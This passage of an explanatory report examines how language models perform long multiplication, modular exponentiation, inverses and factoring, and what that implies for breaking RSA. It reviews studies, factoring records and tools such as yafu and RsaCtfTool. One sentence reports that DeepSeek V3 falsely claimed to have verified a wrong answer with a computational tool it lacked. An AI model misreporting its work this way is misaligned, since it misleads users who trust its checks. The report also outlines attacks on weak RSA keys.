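In 92.7% of the 3,542 cases where the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both even or both odd. Chance would give about 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits are even or odd like the correct one. For example, if the model got the tens digit of 7,006,652 wrong, it would be much more likely to replace the 5 with a 3 or a 7 than with a 4 or a 6. This pattern disappeared in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, where most wrong digits were off by one.

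Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, but they did not examine the model's internals to check. This fits Bai and colleagues' successful model, which represented even digits as corners of one pentagon and odd digits as corners of another. But the pattern may be specific to Qwen models. It was weaker in two other models, at just under 70%, and absent from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, which got fewer than 30% of the products right.

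Wen and colleagues' noisy-carry account of addition did not extend to multiplication. Errors in two-digit products did not cluster where the incoming carry was close to the next whole number, and the best-fitting curve of that kind predicted them worse than a flat line. This may be because carries vary much more in multiplication. The tens column of 99 × 99 produces a carry of 17, while adding three numbers never produces a carry above 2.

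Larger models make more regular errors in multiplication. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested seven Qwen2.5 models on every product up to 99 × 99. In the smallest model, 58% of wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten no greater than 100, leaving the last digit correct, compared with 90% in the largest. The smallest model also did better on products that appear often in web text, but this correlation almost disappeared in the largest models.

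Sato concludes that models move from memorising products to following an algorithm as they grow. The weaker link with web text is good evidence against plain memorisation. The orderly errors are weaker evidence, because a model that combined a rough estimate of the product's size with an exact last digit would make the same kind of mistake.

### A formula for longer numbers

All these tests use short numbers and require immediate answers. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) measured how accuracy falls as problems get longer when models can reason before answering. Among other tasks, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 to multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers.

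Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. At each step of a long calculation only a few digits matter, but the model also gives a little weight to the others. These small disturbances accumulate with the length of the text. Once their total crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. With some further assumptions, this leads to a formula for the accuracy at length c:

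accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of directions an error can take. Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. For q = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), which is easy to compare with the simpler assumption that every token has the same independent chance of being wrong. In this illustration, both curves are set to 90% at 20 digits.

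| Length | Formula with q = 2 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 99.99% | 95% |
| 20 digits | 90% | 90% |
| 40 digits | 44% | 81% |
| 80 digits | 13% | 66% |

Under the formula, accuracy stays close to perfect for short numbers and then drops quickly, so good results at 10 or 20 digits are weak evidence of accuracy at 80 digits. Raju and Netrapalli report that assuming independent errors fits their data badly. Bie and colleagues assumed independence in their formula for carries, and it often worked, but their models gave only the final sum.

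The formula matched the multiplication results of all three models and most of the results on seven other tasks. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because that model uses different methods at different lengths, but it fitted when the prompt prescribed one method. The match does not prove the explanation, because Raju and Netrapalli assume that the disturbances reinforce one another, and a version in which they are unrelated fits about equally well. Their multiplication test also keeps one factor at four digits, so no column contains more than four products of digits. Accuracy would presumably fall faster with two long factors.

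If stray attention is the problem, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, then multiply the polynomials and convert the result back. With this prompt, Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out its working can split a multiplication into small products and reread each one when needed, so it doesn't have to find a middle digit in a single pass. Reasoning models do this before they answer, usually in text the user doesn't see.

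*Emotion Prompts Don't Help. Reasoning Does*, an informal test of models from 2025, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points for numbers of four to seven digits. For numbers of eight to ten digits, almost every answer was wrong either way.

A blog post from May 2025, *are llms any good at mental math*, reproduces some of this working. To multiply 1,234,567 by 8,901,234, OpenAI's o3-mini-high split the second number into 8,900,000 and 1,234, multiplied each part and added the results, which gave the correct 10,989,169,755,678. The same model with less reasoning, o3-mini, correctly rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766, but then rewrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. Every later step was correct, but the answer, 10,987,935,188,678, was too low by exactly 1,000 × 1,234,567, or about 0.01%. Its first four and last three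 digits are right, so neither a rough estimate nor a check of the last digit would have caught the mistake.

DeepSeek V3 calculated the same product several ways, got different results and gave a wrong one as its final answer. It wrote that it had confirmed this answer with a reliable computational tool, but it had no such tool.

For numbers of cryptographic size, the main obstacle is the amount of writing. Schoolbook multiplication of two 617-digit numbers takes 617 × 617 = 380,689 digit products. Writing one row for each digit of the second number, with a running total after each row, takes about 950,000 digits. At three digits per token, that is more than 300,000 tokens, nearly ten times the limit that Mohsenvand set for each reply in the addition test. If errors were independent, the model would need an error rate below about one in 550,000 digit products to have an even chance of getting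 them all right, before counting mistakes in the additions.

Splitting two 617-digit numbers into groups of three digits reduces the work to 206 × 206 = 42,436 products, but each is a three-digit multiplication, which models don't always get right in one step. Karatsuba's method, which replaces four multiplications of half-length numbers with three, brings the number of digit products below 60,000 but requires many extra additions and subtractions. Python multiplies two numbers of this length in a few millionths of a second. Encrypting a message with the usual RSA exponent, 65,537, takes 17 multiplications of this size, each followed by a division.

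### Accuracy without tools in 2026

Models have become much better at multiplying numbers of moderate length. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test by the writer of the May 2025 blog post, gives each model seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In an update on 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite 10.

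In May 2025 no model had solved the nine-digit problem, but a correct answer may have been marked wrong because the grading program used JavaScript's ordinary floating-point numbers, which had rounded the 18-digit solution. The author fixed this for the 2026 update but did not run the older models again, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

*LLM Mental Math* does not state whether the models could reason before answering or use tools, so it is uncertain whether their perfect scores came from calculation in text. The test also has only seven different problems. The nine-digit one is a well-known curiosity, and a model could have memorised its answer, which appears in many places.

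Sato's test is stricter, and the models clearly had no tools. The prompt asked for only the resulting number, though Sato does not give the setting for hidden reasoning. Sato reports the zero-error horizon rather than an average. This is the largest n for which a model correctly multiplies every pair of numbers up to n. The December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 has a horizon of 126, so it got all 15,876 products right. For 127 × 82, it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414, an error of one in the middle digit.

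This measure, the horizon, reveals errors that an average hides. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The horizon is also unstable, because a single wrong product sets it. Across five wordings of the prompt, the horizon of Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 26 to 43.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 multiplied nine-digit numbers correctly, while the slightly older GPT-5.2 failed at multiplying a three-digit number by a two-digit one. The most likely reason for the difference, apart from progress between versions, is that Sato searched thousands of products for a single failure, whereas *LLM Mental Math* tried seven. Different amounts of reasoning could also have contributed. Neither test includes the models released since June or goes beyond nine digits, and a 2048-bit modulus is almost 70 times as long.

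## Modular powers and inverses

Decrypting an RSA message takes a long chain of multiplications, each followed by a division that keeps only the remainder. Each result is used in the next step, so one error can corrupt the decrypted message. Wang and colleagues report two small problems of this kind that well-known models of 2025 got wrong in multiple-choice questions without a calculator. The numbers are small enough to trace an error through to the final answer.

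### Square and multiply

With the toy RSA key, decrypting 44 means calculating 44^23 mod 187. Multiplying 44 by itself 22 times would give the answer, but a real secret exponent has up to 617 digits, and no computer could perform a number of multiplications that large. The standard method, square-and-multiply, squares the number repeatedly and multiplies together the powers whose exponents add up to the secret exponent, reducing by the modulus after each step.

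Squaring 44 gives 1,936 = 10 × 187 + 66, which leaves a remainder of 66. Squaring 66 gives 4,356, which leaves 55. Squaring 55 gives 3,025, which leaves 33, and squaring 33 gives 1,089, which leaves 154. These are the remainders of 44^2, 44^4, 44^8 and 44^16. Since 23 = 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, 44^23 has the same remainder as 154 × 55 × 66 × 44. Multiplying these in order and reducing after each step gives 55, then 77, then 22, the original message. This takes seven multiplications instead of 22, and no intermediate number is larger than 8,470.

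GPT-4.1 incorrectly calculated 44^2 mod 187 as 65. Its final answer was "None of the above", although 22 was one of the options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got this square wrong. The table shows how GPT-4.1's error carries through the rest of the calculation, assuming every later step is right.

| Power | Correct remainder | Remainder after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 44^2 | 66 | 65 |
| 44^4 | 55 | 111 |
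| 44^8 | 33 | 166 |
| 44^16 | 154 | 67 |
| 44^23 | 22 | 66 |

The final 66 shows no sign of the error. It is in the right range and is a multiple of 11, as every power of 44 must be modulo 187. A careful reader could catch the error at 65, which is not a multiple of 11, but the last multiplication by 44 makes the result a multiple of 11 again. This check doesn't work for real keys, because a ciphertext almost never shares a factor with the modulus.

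Encrypting the answer again exposes the error. With the public exponent 7, 66 encrypts to 110 and 22 encrypts to 44. Each encryption takes only four multiplications, so a model could have tested the listed options without using the secret exponent.

### Why no answer is nearly right

GPT-4.1's 65 is the remainder of 1,935, one less than the correct square, 1,936. Without the modulus, this would be a small error. The number 44^23 has 38 digits, and starting from 1,935 makes it about 0.6% too low. But that 0.6% is a 36-digit number. Remainders modulo 187 repeat every 187 numbers, and an error of this size spans more than 10^33 of those cycles, so a small relative error doesn't keep the final remainder close to the correct one.

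The same thing happens step by step. Squaring x + e instead of x adds 2xe + e² to the result. An error of −1 in 66 therefore becomes −132 + 1 = −131, which is 56 modulo 187. The next squaring turns that error into 133. An error stays small only if it occurs at the end. If the last remainder were off by one, the message V would come out as U or W.

Attacks on lattice-based cryptography, a newer family of methods, run into the same problem. In Learning With Errors, the mathematical problem behind many of these schemes, the secret is a list of numbers, and each public value is a sum of multiples of them plus a little random noise, reduced modulo q. In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a guessed secret by subtracting its predictions from the public values. With q = 251 and typical noise of 3, the differences have a standard deviation of about 3 if the guess is correct. If even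 one entry is wrong, they spread almost evenly over all 251 remainders, with a standard deviation of about 72.5.

This makes the secret hard to find by gradual improvement. Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for modular multiplication*, looked for a single secret multiplier by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a guess to reduce the error. The error had one deep minimum at the secret and was much flatter elsewhere. For the prime 222,553, the search found 14 of 20 secrets, in 2,952 to 172,156 steps. Overall, the method was not consistently much better than trying every value.

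Rough predictions can still help an attacker who has many public values made with the same secret. One of Wenger and colleagues' recovery methods needs a model whose predictions fall within 0.1q of the true value more than 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It worked for secrets made up of zeros and a few ones. Individual errors matter less in this attack because it combines many separate predictions. Errors do not average out in RSA decryption because each step depends on the one before.

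### Inverses by Euclid's algorithm

The second problem was to find 14 × 44^-1 mod 67, which means dividing 14 by 44 in arithmetic modulo 67. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 both got it wrong. The first step is to find the inverse of 44.

The extended Euclidean algorithm divides 67 by 44, then 44 by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 1. For each remainder, it also records a multiplier, the number whose product with 44 leaves that remainder modulo 67. The multipliers start at 0 for 67 and 1 for 44, and each new one is the multiplier two places before it minus the current quotient times the one just before it.

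| Division | Remainder | Multiplier of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 67 = 1 × 44 + 23 | 23 | 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 |
| 44 = 1 × 23 + 21 | 21 | 1 − 1 × (−1) = 2 |
| 23 = 1 × 21 + 2 | 2 | −1 − 1 × 2 = −3 |
| 21 = 10 × 2 + 1 | 1 | 2 − 10 × (−3) = 32 |

The inverse of 44 modulo 67 is 32, since 32 × 44 = 1,408 = 21 × 67 + 1. Multiplying 14 by 32 gives 448, which leaves a remainder of 46 when divided by 67. An inverse that is off by one is useless here either way, because 31 × 44 leaves 24 and 33 × 44 leaves 45, when the remainder should be 1. The answer can be checked with one multiplication, since 46 × 44 = 2,024, which leaves 14.

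These two examples show that such errors happened, but not how often. The models also ran without a separate reasoning stage, although the prompt asked for an analysis before the answer.

Attacks on RSA often require modular inverses. An attacker who has factored n still has to invert e to get d. When e is 65,537, this takes one long division and then usually about ten short ones. In the BlueHens challenge, the two exponents are 71 and 101, and 71 × 37 − 101 × 26 = 1. The solver therefore raises the first ciphertext to the power 37 and divides by the 26th power of the second. That division needs the inverse of a number with about 300 digits, which Euclid's algorithm finds in around 600 steps.

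### Three thousand multiplications in a row

About half the bits of a 2048-bit secret exponent are ones, so square-and-multiply needs 2,047 squarings and about 1,000 further multiplications, or roughly 3,070 in total. If each is right with the same probability, independently of the others, that probability must be about 99.98% for an even chance of recovering the message, which allows one error in about 4,400 multiplications. Encrypting with the exponent 65,537 takes only 17 multiplications, so 96% accuracy on each is enough for an even chance. Checking a decrypted message in text by re-encrypting it is therefore much easier than producing it.

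The best models of late 2026 may make fewer than one error in 4,400 products of short numbers, but current tests are too small to show it. In Mohsenvand's comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got all 120 products right, with factors of 2 to 20 digits. Showing that error rate would take about 13,000 products without a mistake. A test for RSA would also have to use 617-digit numbers and follow each product with a division. Writing out the 3,070 products by the school method would take nearly a billion tokens, not counting the divisions.

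Checking each step would make the requirement less strict. A number leaves the same remainder on division by 9 as the sum of its digits. The digits of 44 add up to 8, and 8 × 8 = 64 leaves 1, so 44^2 must also leave 1. The 1,935 implied by GPT-4.1's answer leaves 0, so it is wrong. About one in nine random errors would pass this test. If the model repeated every step that failed, an error rate of about one in 500 multiplications would be low enough.

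Mohsenvand's Sketchpad could in principle do the whole calculation exactly. Its guarantee also covers multiplication and division of any length, and Mohsenvand proved that the guarantee still holds when such procedures run in sequence, provided the surrounding program passes the numbers on correctly. Sketchpad already finds greatest common divisors with Euclid's algorithm, and it solved all 50 test problems, with numbers up to 999, in a median of seven seconds each. Mohsenvand did not test modular powers. At Sketchpad's addition speed, and with at least one step for every product of two digits, a single RSA decryption would take more than three years.

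### What small transformers learn

Researchers have also trained small transformers to give the remainder without writing out any steps. This can work perfectly with a small, fixed modulus. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a one-layer model to multiply modulo 113, using 3,763 of the 12,544 possible pairs, and it eventually got all the others right. The model had memorised the training pairs after about 500 passes through the data, but it only began to solve new ones between passes 9,000 and 14,000. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

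The model's method turns multiplication into addition. When divided by 113, the powers of 3 leave every remainder from 1 to 112 before they repeat, so each of these numbers has a matching exponent, called its discrete logarithm. For example, 3^8 leaves 7 and 3^5 leaves 17. To multiply 7 by 17, the model adds 8 and 5 to get 13, and 3^13 leaves 6, which is correct because 7 × 17 = 119 = 113 + 6. The model represents each exponent as positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks that run at different speeds. It adds exponents by rotating these positions, and only the right answer matches all of them at once.

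Earlier researchers had missed this pattern because they arranged the numbers in ordinary order. Nguyen arranged them by discrete logarithm and found that 496 of the 512 neurons in the model's middle layer each responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in ordinary order. Nguyen found the same mechanism for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of repeated training runs for 113.

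This also explains why modular multiplication need not be harder to learn than modular addition. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that, with well-chosen settings, a small transformer took 0.69 times as long to learn multiplication modulo 97 as to learn addition. Ordinary multiplication, which involves carries and produces answers with many digits, has no such shortcut.

The method needs to change for RSA moduli because they are products of primes. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both leave 12, so multiplying by 3 loses information and no single list of exponents covers every number. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on 30% of the multiplication table for each of the moduli 113, 143, 154 and 165. They say the models mastered the complete table but don't report accuracy for each modulus.

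Their main example is the modulus 165 = 3 × 5 × 11. The model sorts the numbers into eight groups by the factors they share with 165. The 80 numbers that share none form one group, and 0 is in a group by itself. Within each group, multiplication can again become addition on clocks. Predictions based on this account explained between 71% and 99% of the variation in the model's output scores, depending on the group. Chen and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational, since they did not alter the model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed.

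Powers are harder to learn, especially when the modulus varies. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a four-layer model to compute a^b mod c, with a and b up to a million and c from 1 to 100. Its accuracy depended heavily on how they chose the training examples.

| How the examples were chosen | Answers as they came | All answers equally common |
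|---|---|---|
| All values of a and b equally likely | 13.2% | 28.1% |
| Small values of a and b more likely | 80.4% | 79.2% |

The model learned related moduli together. Between passes 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy for moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose from about 20% to 100%. This makes mathematical sense because a number's remainder modulo 46 follows from its remainders modulo 2 and 23. But Africa and colleagues found no clear trace of such structure in the model's representations of the numbers.

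The model's errors were also systematic. At an early stage, it answered 19 in all 10,012 test cases where the right answer was 91. Asking such a model repeatedly and taking the most common answer would not correct these errors.

Even 80% is less impressive than the size of the inputs suggests. For a given modulus c, only the remainder of a matters, and its powers start repeating after at most c steps. The moduli up to 100 therefore give at most 338,350 different cases in total, far fewer than the model's roughly 750 million training examples. Nguyen reports a preliminary result of 100% for a^b modulo 41 with a two-layer model but has not yet worked out how that model computes the answer.

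### From 113 to 617 digits

Nguyen's model stores a separate set of values for each of the 112 numbers it multiplies. A 617-digit modulus has more than 10^616 remainders, far too many to store or learn one at a time. The model also can't calculate the discrete logarithm of a number it wasn't trained on. Nobody knows a fast way to calculate discrete logarithms modulo a large prime on an ordinary computer, and the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, another widely used system, depends on this difficulty.

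Chen and colleagues' mechanism depends on the factors of the modulus. For the toy modulus 187 = 11 × 17, the clocks would have to repeat after p − 1 = 10 and q − 1 = 16 steps. Anyone who knows these two numbers can work out the secret exponent, so a model that multiplied this way modulo a real RSA modulus would already contain the information needed to break the key.

More examples don't solve the problem. Wenger and colleagues also trained models to multiply by one fixed secret number modulo one fixed prime. The models reached 95% accuracy for primes of up to 22 bits, or about four million, but not for a 23-bit prime, even after 90 million examples. The successful models needed 10 to 50 times as many examples as there were possible inputs, so nearly every test question had already appeared in training.

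Lauter and colleagues' models mostly scored 0% on inputs missing from the training data, even with primes below 300. The researchers stopped training once the error on new inputs had risen for five passes in a row. This rule may have ended some runs too early, because Nguyen's model needed thousands of passes after memorising its examples to generalise.

A different modulus also changes the answers. The product 7 × 17 leaves 6 modulo 113 but 22 modulo 97, and a model trained only on 113 has no examples from which to learn the second answer. The best evidence that a transformer can adapt is in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* by Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025). They trained models to continue sequences in which each number x leads to ax + c mod m, with a and c unknown. When m stayed the same, the models succeeded for m up to 2^32, or about four billion. For moduli absent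 from training, they succeeded up to 2^16 = 65,536.

In the second case, the model first estimates the modulus from the sequence and then uses the modulus's prime factors. If the modulus is 2,048, the last binary digit repeats every two steps, the last two every four steps, and so on, so the model can copy these digits from earlier in the sequence. An RSA modulus has only two prime factors, each about 308 digits long, and the corresponding cycles can be far too long for a model to see one repeat. Training also gets harder as the modulus grows. In experiments with test moduli of a few thousand, the number of different training moduli needed for good results was about a quarter of the test modulus.

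Longer sequences help, but the length required grows with the modulus m. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) covers a harder type of generator, for which a model needed about half the square root of m numbers to reach 90% accuracy. The Python library NumPy uses a generator of this type by default, with m = 2^128. If the trend continued, a model would need about nine billion billion numbers to reach the same accuracy.

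## Factoring, and the programs that automate it

Adding, multiplying, taking modular powers and finding inverses follow fixed procedures that take at most a few thousand long multiplications or divisions, even with 617-digit numbers. Nobody has published a comparably fast procedure for factoring on an ordinary computer, or proved that none exists. All known methods are searches, and for a product of two large random primes, their running time grows far faster than the number of digits, although one multiplication is enough to check the result.

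A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to factor numbers quickly, but no one has built a machine big enough, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains. The largest number researchers have reliably factored this way is 21.

### Small factors and close primes

The simplest method is trial division, which divides the number by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until one prime leaves no remainder. For 5,959 this takes 17 divisions, because the smaller factor, 59, is the 17th prime. Each extra digit in the smaller prime makes the search roughly ten times as long. For a 2048-bit RSA key, there are more than 10^305 primes to try.

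Fermat's method looks for two squares whose difference is n, since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). It starts with a as the first whole number above the square root of n, which is 78 when n is 5,959.

| a | a² − 5,959 | Is it a square? |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 125 | no |
| 79 | 282 | no |
| 80 | 441 | yes, 21² |

The factors are therefore 80 − 21 = 59 and 80 + 21 = 101. The toy RSA modulus, 187, takes only one step, because 14² − 187 = 9 = 3², which gives 11 and 17.

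Fermat's method takes about (p − q)² / (8√n) steps to factor n = pq, so it is fast only if the primes are close together. If the two primes of a 2048-bit key differed by 10^157, they would agree in roughly their first 150 digits, and the method would find them in under 100,000 steps. Primes chosen at random usually differ within the first digit or two, and the search would take around 10^305 steps. Experimenters have factored 200,099 and 291,311 with quantum hardware, but both numbers have close factors, and Fermat's method needs only three steps for the first and one for the second.

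Pollard's p − 1 method uses the same repeating cycles that make RSA decryption work. Any power of 2 whose exponent is a multiple of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. An attacker who doesn't know the factor 11 can try the exponent 60, the smallest number divisible by everything from 1 to 6. Dividing 2^60 by 187 leaves 67. Subtracting 1 gives 66, and the greatest common divisor of 66 and 187 is 11. The method succeeds when p − 1 has only small prime factors, as 10 = 2 × 5 does. For a random 308-digit prime, p − 1 almost always has a very large prime factor.

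The elliptic-curve method gives the attacker more chances. It replaces powers with repeated addition of points on a curve, and the number of points on the curve modulo p takes the place of p − 1. This number varies from curve to curve but stays fairly close to p (between 6 and 18 for p = 11). If one curve has an unsuitable number of points, the program tries another.

The running time depends mainly on the size of the smallest prime factor, p, and grows roughly as exp(√(2 ln p ln ln p)). It grows much more slowly than the running time of trial division, but by this estimate a 308-digit prime still takes about 10^27 times as much work to find as a 50-digit one. The length of n matters far less. Scientific American reports that in 2019 Eric Lu found a factor of a number with more than 25 million digits, though the factor itself was much smaller.

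### Combining squares

The quadratic sieve and the number field sieve extend Fermat's idea by multiplying several non-square differences to get a square. They don't require a small factor or close primes.

Fermat's method would need 17 steps to factor n = 1,649, trying each number from 41 to 57. But the first and third steps are enough to find the factors. They give 41² − 1,649 = 32 and 43² − 1,649 = 200. Neither result is a square, but their product is 6,400 = 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. The product 41 × 43 = 1,763 leaves a remainder of 114, and 114 − 80 = 34. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

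A program does this in two main stages. The sieving stage collects millions of numbers that split completely into small primes, as 32 = 2^5 and 200 = 2^3 × 5^2 do. The matrix stage then finds a set of these numbers whose product contains every prime an even number of times, which makes the product a square. The matrix for a 155-digit number factored in 1999 had 6.7 million rows. Some sets yield only the trivial factors 1 and n, so the program may have to try several. The team that factored the 130-digit challenge number in 1996 succeeded on the third attempt.

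The number field sieve works in two number systems at once, which keeps the numbers it has to split much smaller. It is the fastest published method for large numbers without a special form, and its cost grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

| Method | Works quickly when | What mainly determines the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | one prime is very small | size of the smaller prime |
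| Fermat's method | the primes are close together | difference between the primes |
| Pollard's p − 1 | p − 1 has only small factors | largest factors of p − 1 |
| Elliptic-curve method | one prime is fairly small | size of the smaller prime |
| Number field sieve | n is not too long | length of n |

Ordinary hardware can factor numbers of about 100 digits. Stamm-Wilbrandt timed msieve, an open-source factoring program, on one desktop processor. It took a second for a 59-digit number, 70 seconds for 79 digits, about an hour and a half for 100, and nearly 14 hours for 110, which is about nine times as long as for 100.

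Graphics processors (GPUs) can speed this up considerably. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, which runs the quadratic sieve entirely on GPUs, factored the same 100-digit number in 51 seconds on a data-centre GPU and in 40 minutes on a 25-watt board. A 155-digit number took about 700 GPU-hours.

### From RSA-129 to RSA-896

RSA Laboratories published a series of challenge numbers from 1991 onwards, and factoring records usually refer to these. Early names give the number's length in decimal digits and most later names give it in bits, so RSA-250 is longer than RSA-768.

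| Number | Digits | Factored | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 129 | April 1994 | computers of about 600 volunteers |
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | almost 2,000 processor-core years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | about 2,700 processor-core years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 3 September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

The current public record for factoring an RSA modulus is RSA-896, a 270-digit number that Weis factored with Claude's help. In November 2026 Lu, who works at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-270, which has the same number of digits but is slightly smaller. Numbers of a special form, which RSA moduli don't have, can be easier to factor. In September 2026 a variant of the number field sieve factored one such number, the 385-digit 2^1277 − 1.

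The record stood at 250 digits for more than six years. Factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, 2,450 for sieving and 250 for the matrix (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). The team used CADO-NFS, an open-source implementation of the number field sieve. Lu and Weis both adapted it to run on GPUs. Lu did so with Devin, Cognition's programming agent, and ran the job on the company's spare GPUs. At market prices, the computing time for RSA-260 would have cost about $400,000.

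AI contributed to both records, but neither involved a new factoring method. According to Newsroom America, Claude coordinated computing capacity for RSA-896 and did not discover an algorithm. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that factoring RSA-260 was "certainly feasible", though not easy.

The cost formula gives a rough idea of how far these records are from the keys in use. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that a 1024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. That would take about ten months at the average pace of Weis's ten-day run, and would cost about $27 million at Lu's price per GPU-year. A 2048-bit number would take about 3.5 × 10^10 times as much work as RSA-896, or around a trillion GPU-years.

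These figures could be well off, because the formula leaves out smaller terms and memory limits, which matter most in the matrix stage. But even if they are 1,000 times too high, breaking a 2048-bit key would still take a billion GPU-years.

### What a model can do without a program

A language model can recall many small factorisations, such as 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, and may also recall famous large ones. The two prime factors of RSA-129, for example, have been public since 1994. A model that outputs them is recalling them, so a fair test of factoring needs freshly generated numbers.

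Models can also find factors by noticing patterns in a number's digits. A number that ends in 5 is a multiple of 5, and a number whose digit sum is divisible by 3 is a multiple of 3. A less obvious example is 10,002,200,057, which can be read as 10^10 + 22 × 10^5 + 57. Since 3 and 19 have sum 22 and product 57, the factors are 100,003 and 100,019. Long runs of zeros in a modulus can reveal badly chosen primes in the same way, and a model can spot them without a long calculation.

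If a model can't recall the factors or use the number's structure to find them, it has to search or guess. A wrong guess can look convincing. If the number is 5,959, the guess 47 × 127 has two prime factors, and its product, 5,969, has the same first two digits and last digit. With real keys, checking a guess in text means multiplying two 308-digit numbers, which takes almost 95,000 single-digit multiplications.

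Searching for factors by writing out each step in text quickly takes too many tokens. Trial division of a product of two four-digit primes takes up to 1,229 divisions. At 20 tokens each, that is about 25,000 tokens, or three-quarters of the limit that Mohsenvand set for each reply in the addition test. For two six-digit primes, it takes up to 78,498 divisions and about 1.6 million tokens. Better methods need far fewer steps, but each step is a modular multiplication that has to be exact.

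Few measurements show how far current models get with such searches, because arithmetic tests mostly cover addition and multiplication. The 270-digit record took so much computation that a model cannot factor a sound RSA modulus by working in text.

### yafu

The program yafu takes a whole number, or a formula for one, and returns its prime factors. It starts with quick methods, including trial division, Fermat's method and Pollard's p − 1. It then runs the elliptic curve method for a while, in case one of the factors is fairly small. If a composite number remains, yafu moves on to the quadratic sieve or, above roughly 100 digits, to the number field sieve. It divides out each factor it finds and continues with what is left.

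This order makes sense because the early methods take little computation compared with a sieve. It also means the user doesn't need to know what kind of number they are factoring. In June 2025, yafu's quadratic sieve factored RSA-100 in 108 seconds on 32 server cores.

For numbers of up to about 160 digits, the range that yafu's developer recommends, the sieve should eventually succeed whatever the primes are like. The main obstacle is time. On a 617-digit modulus with two large random primes, yafu's quick methods would find nothing, and it would then start a job that no existing computer could finish. A model that has started yafu on such a number can't tell from a lack of output whether the job will take an hour or a trillion years, so it has to estimate the running time from the number of digits.

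### RsaCtfTool

RsaCtfTool is designed for flawed keys. It takes a public key, either as a file or as the numbers n and e, and optionally a ciphertext. It can also take several keys at once. It tries a list of attacks, with a time limit for the slow ones, until one succeeds, then outputs the private key or the decrypted message. Many of the attacks factor n, but some recover the secret exponent or the message in other ways.

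| Weakness | How it can arise | Toy example or method |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prime | two devices generate the same prime | 187 and 209 have the common divisor 11 |
| Close primes | the program takes q as the next prime after p | Fermat's method |
| Small public exponent and short message | the power never exceeds n | with e = 3, the message 5 becomes 125, whose cube root is 5 |
| Small secret exponent | the owner wants faster decryption | continued fractions or lattice reduction |
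| Patterned primes | the generator is faulty or the puzzle-setter chose a pattern | a search restricted to that pattern |

The attack in the first example uses Euclid's algorithm, which finds a common prime of two 617-digit moduli in a fraction of a second, even though factoring either one alone would be infeasible. The attack needs both keys, so it fails if the user supplies only one.

The tool can also look up the modulus in FactorDB, a public database of known factorisations. This works for numbers that somebody has already factored and entered, including many from past competitions. The lookup involves no cryptanalysis, so a model that solves an old challenge this way has not shown that it can find the flaw. The lookup also sends the modulus to an outside website.

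RsaCtfTool also includes general factoring methods, such as elliptic curves and the quadratic sieve. It can pass n to z3 as a constraint problem, but this is practical only for small numbers. If every attack fails or runs out of time, the key may still have a weakness that the tool doesn't cover, or one that it would find with different inputs or more time. In many challenges the flaw is in the source code of the encryption program, which RsaCtfTool does not read.

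None of these attacks works on a soundly generated 2048-bit key. Its primes are large, random and far apart, and no other key uses either of them. Both p − 1 and q − 1 have large prime factors, the secret exponent is long, and no database lists the modulus's factors. A sound encryption program also pads each message with random data, which rules out the cube-root attack. RsaCtfTool can therefore save time on a weak key, but it can't break a sound one, however well the model operates it.

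### Better algorithms

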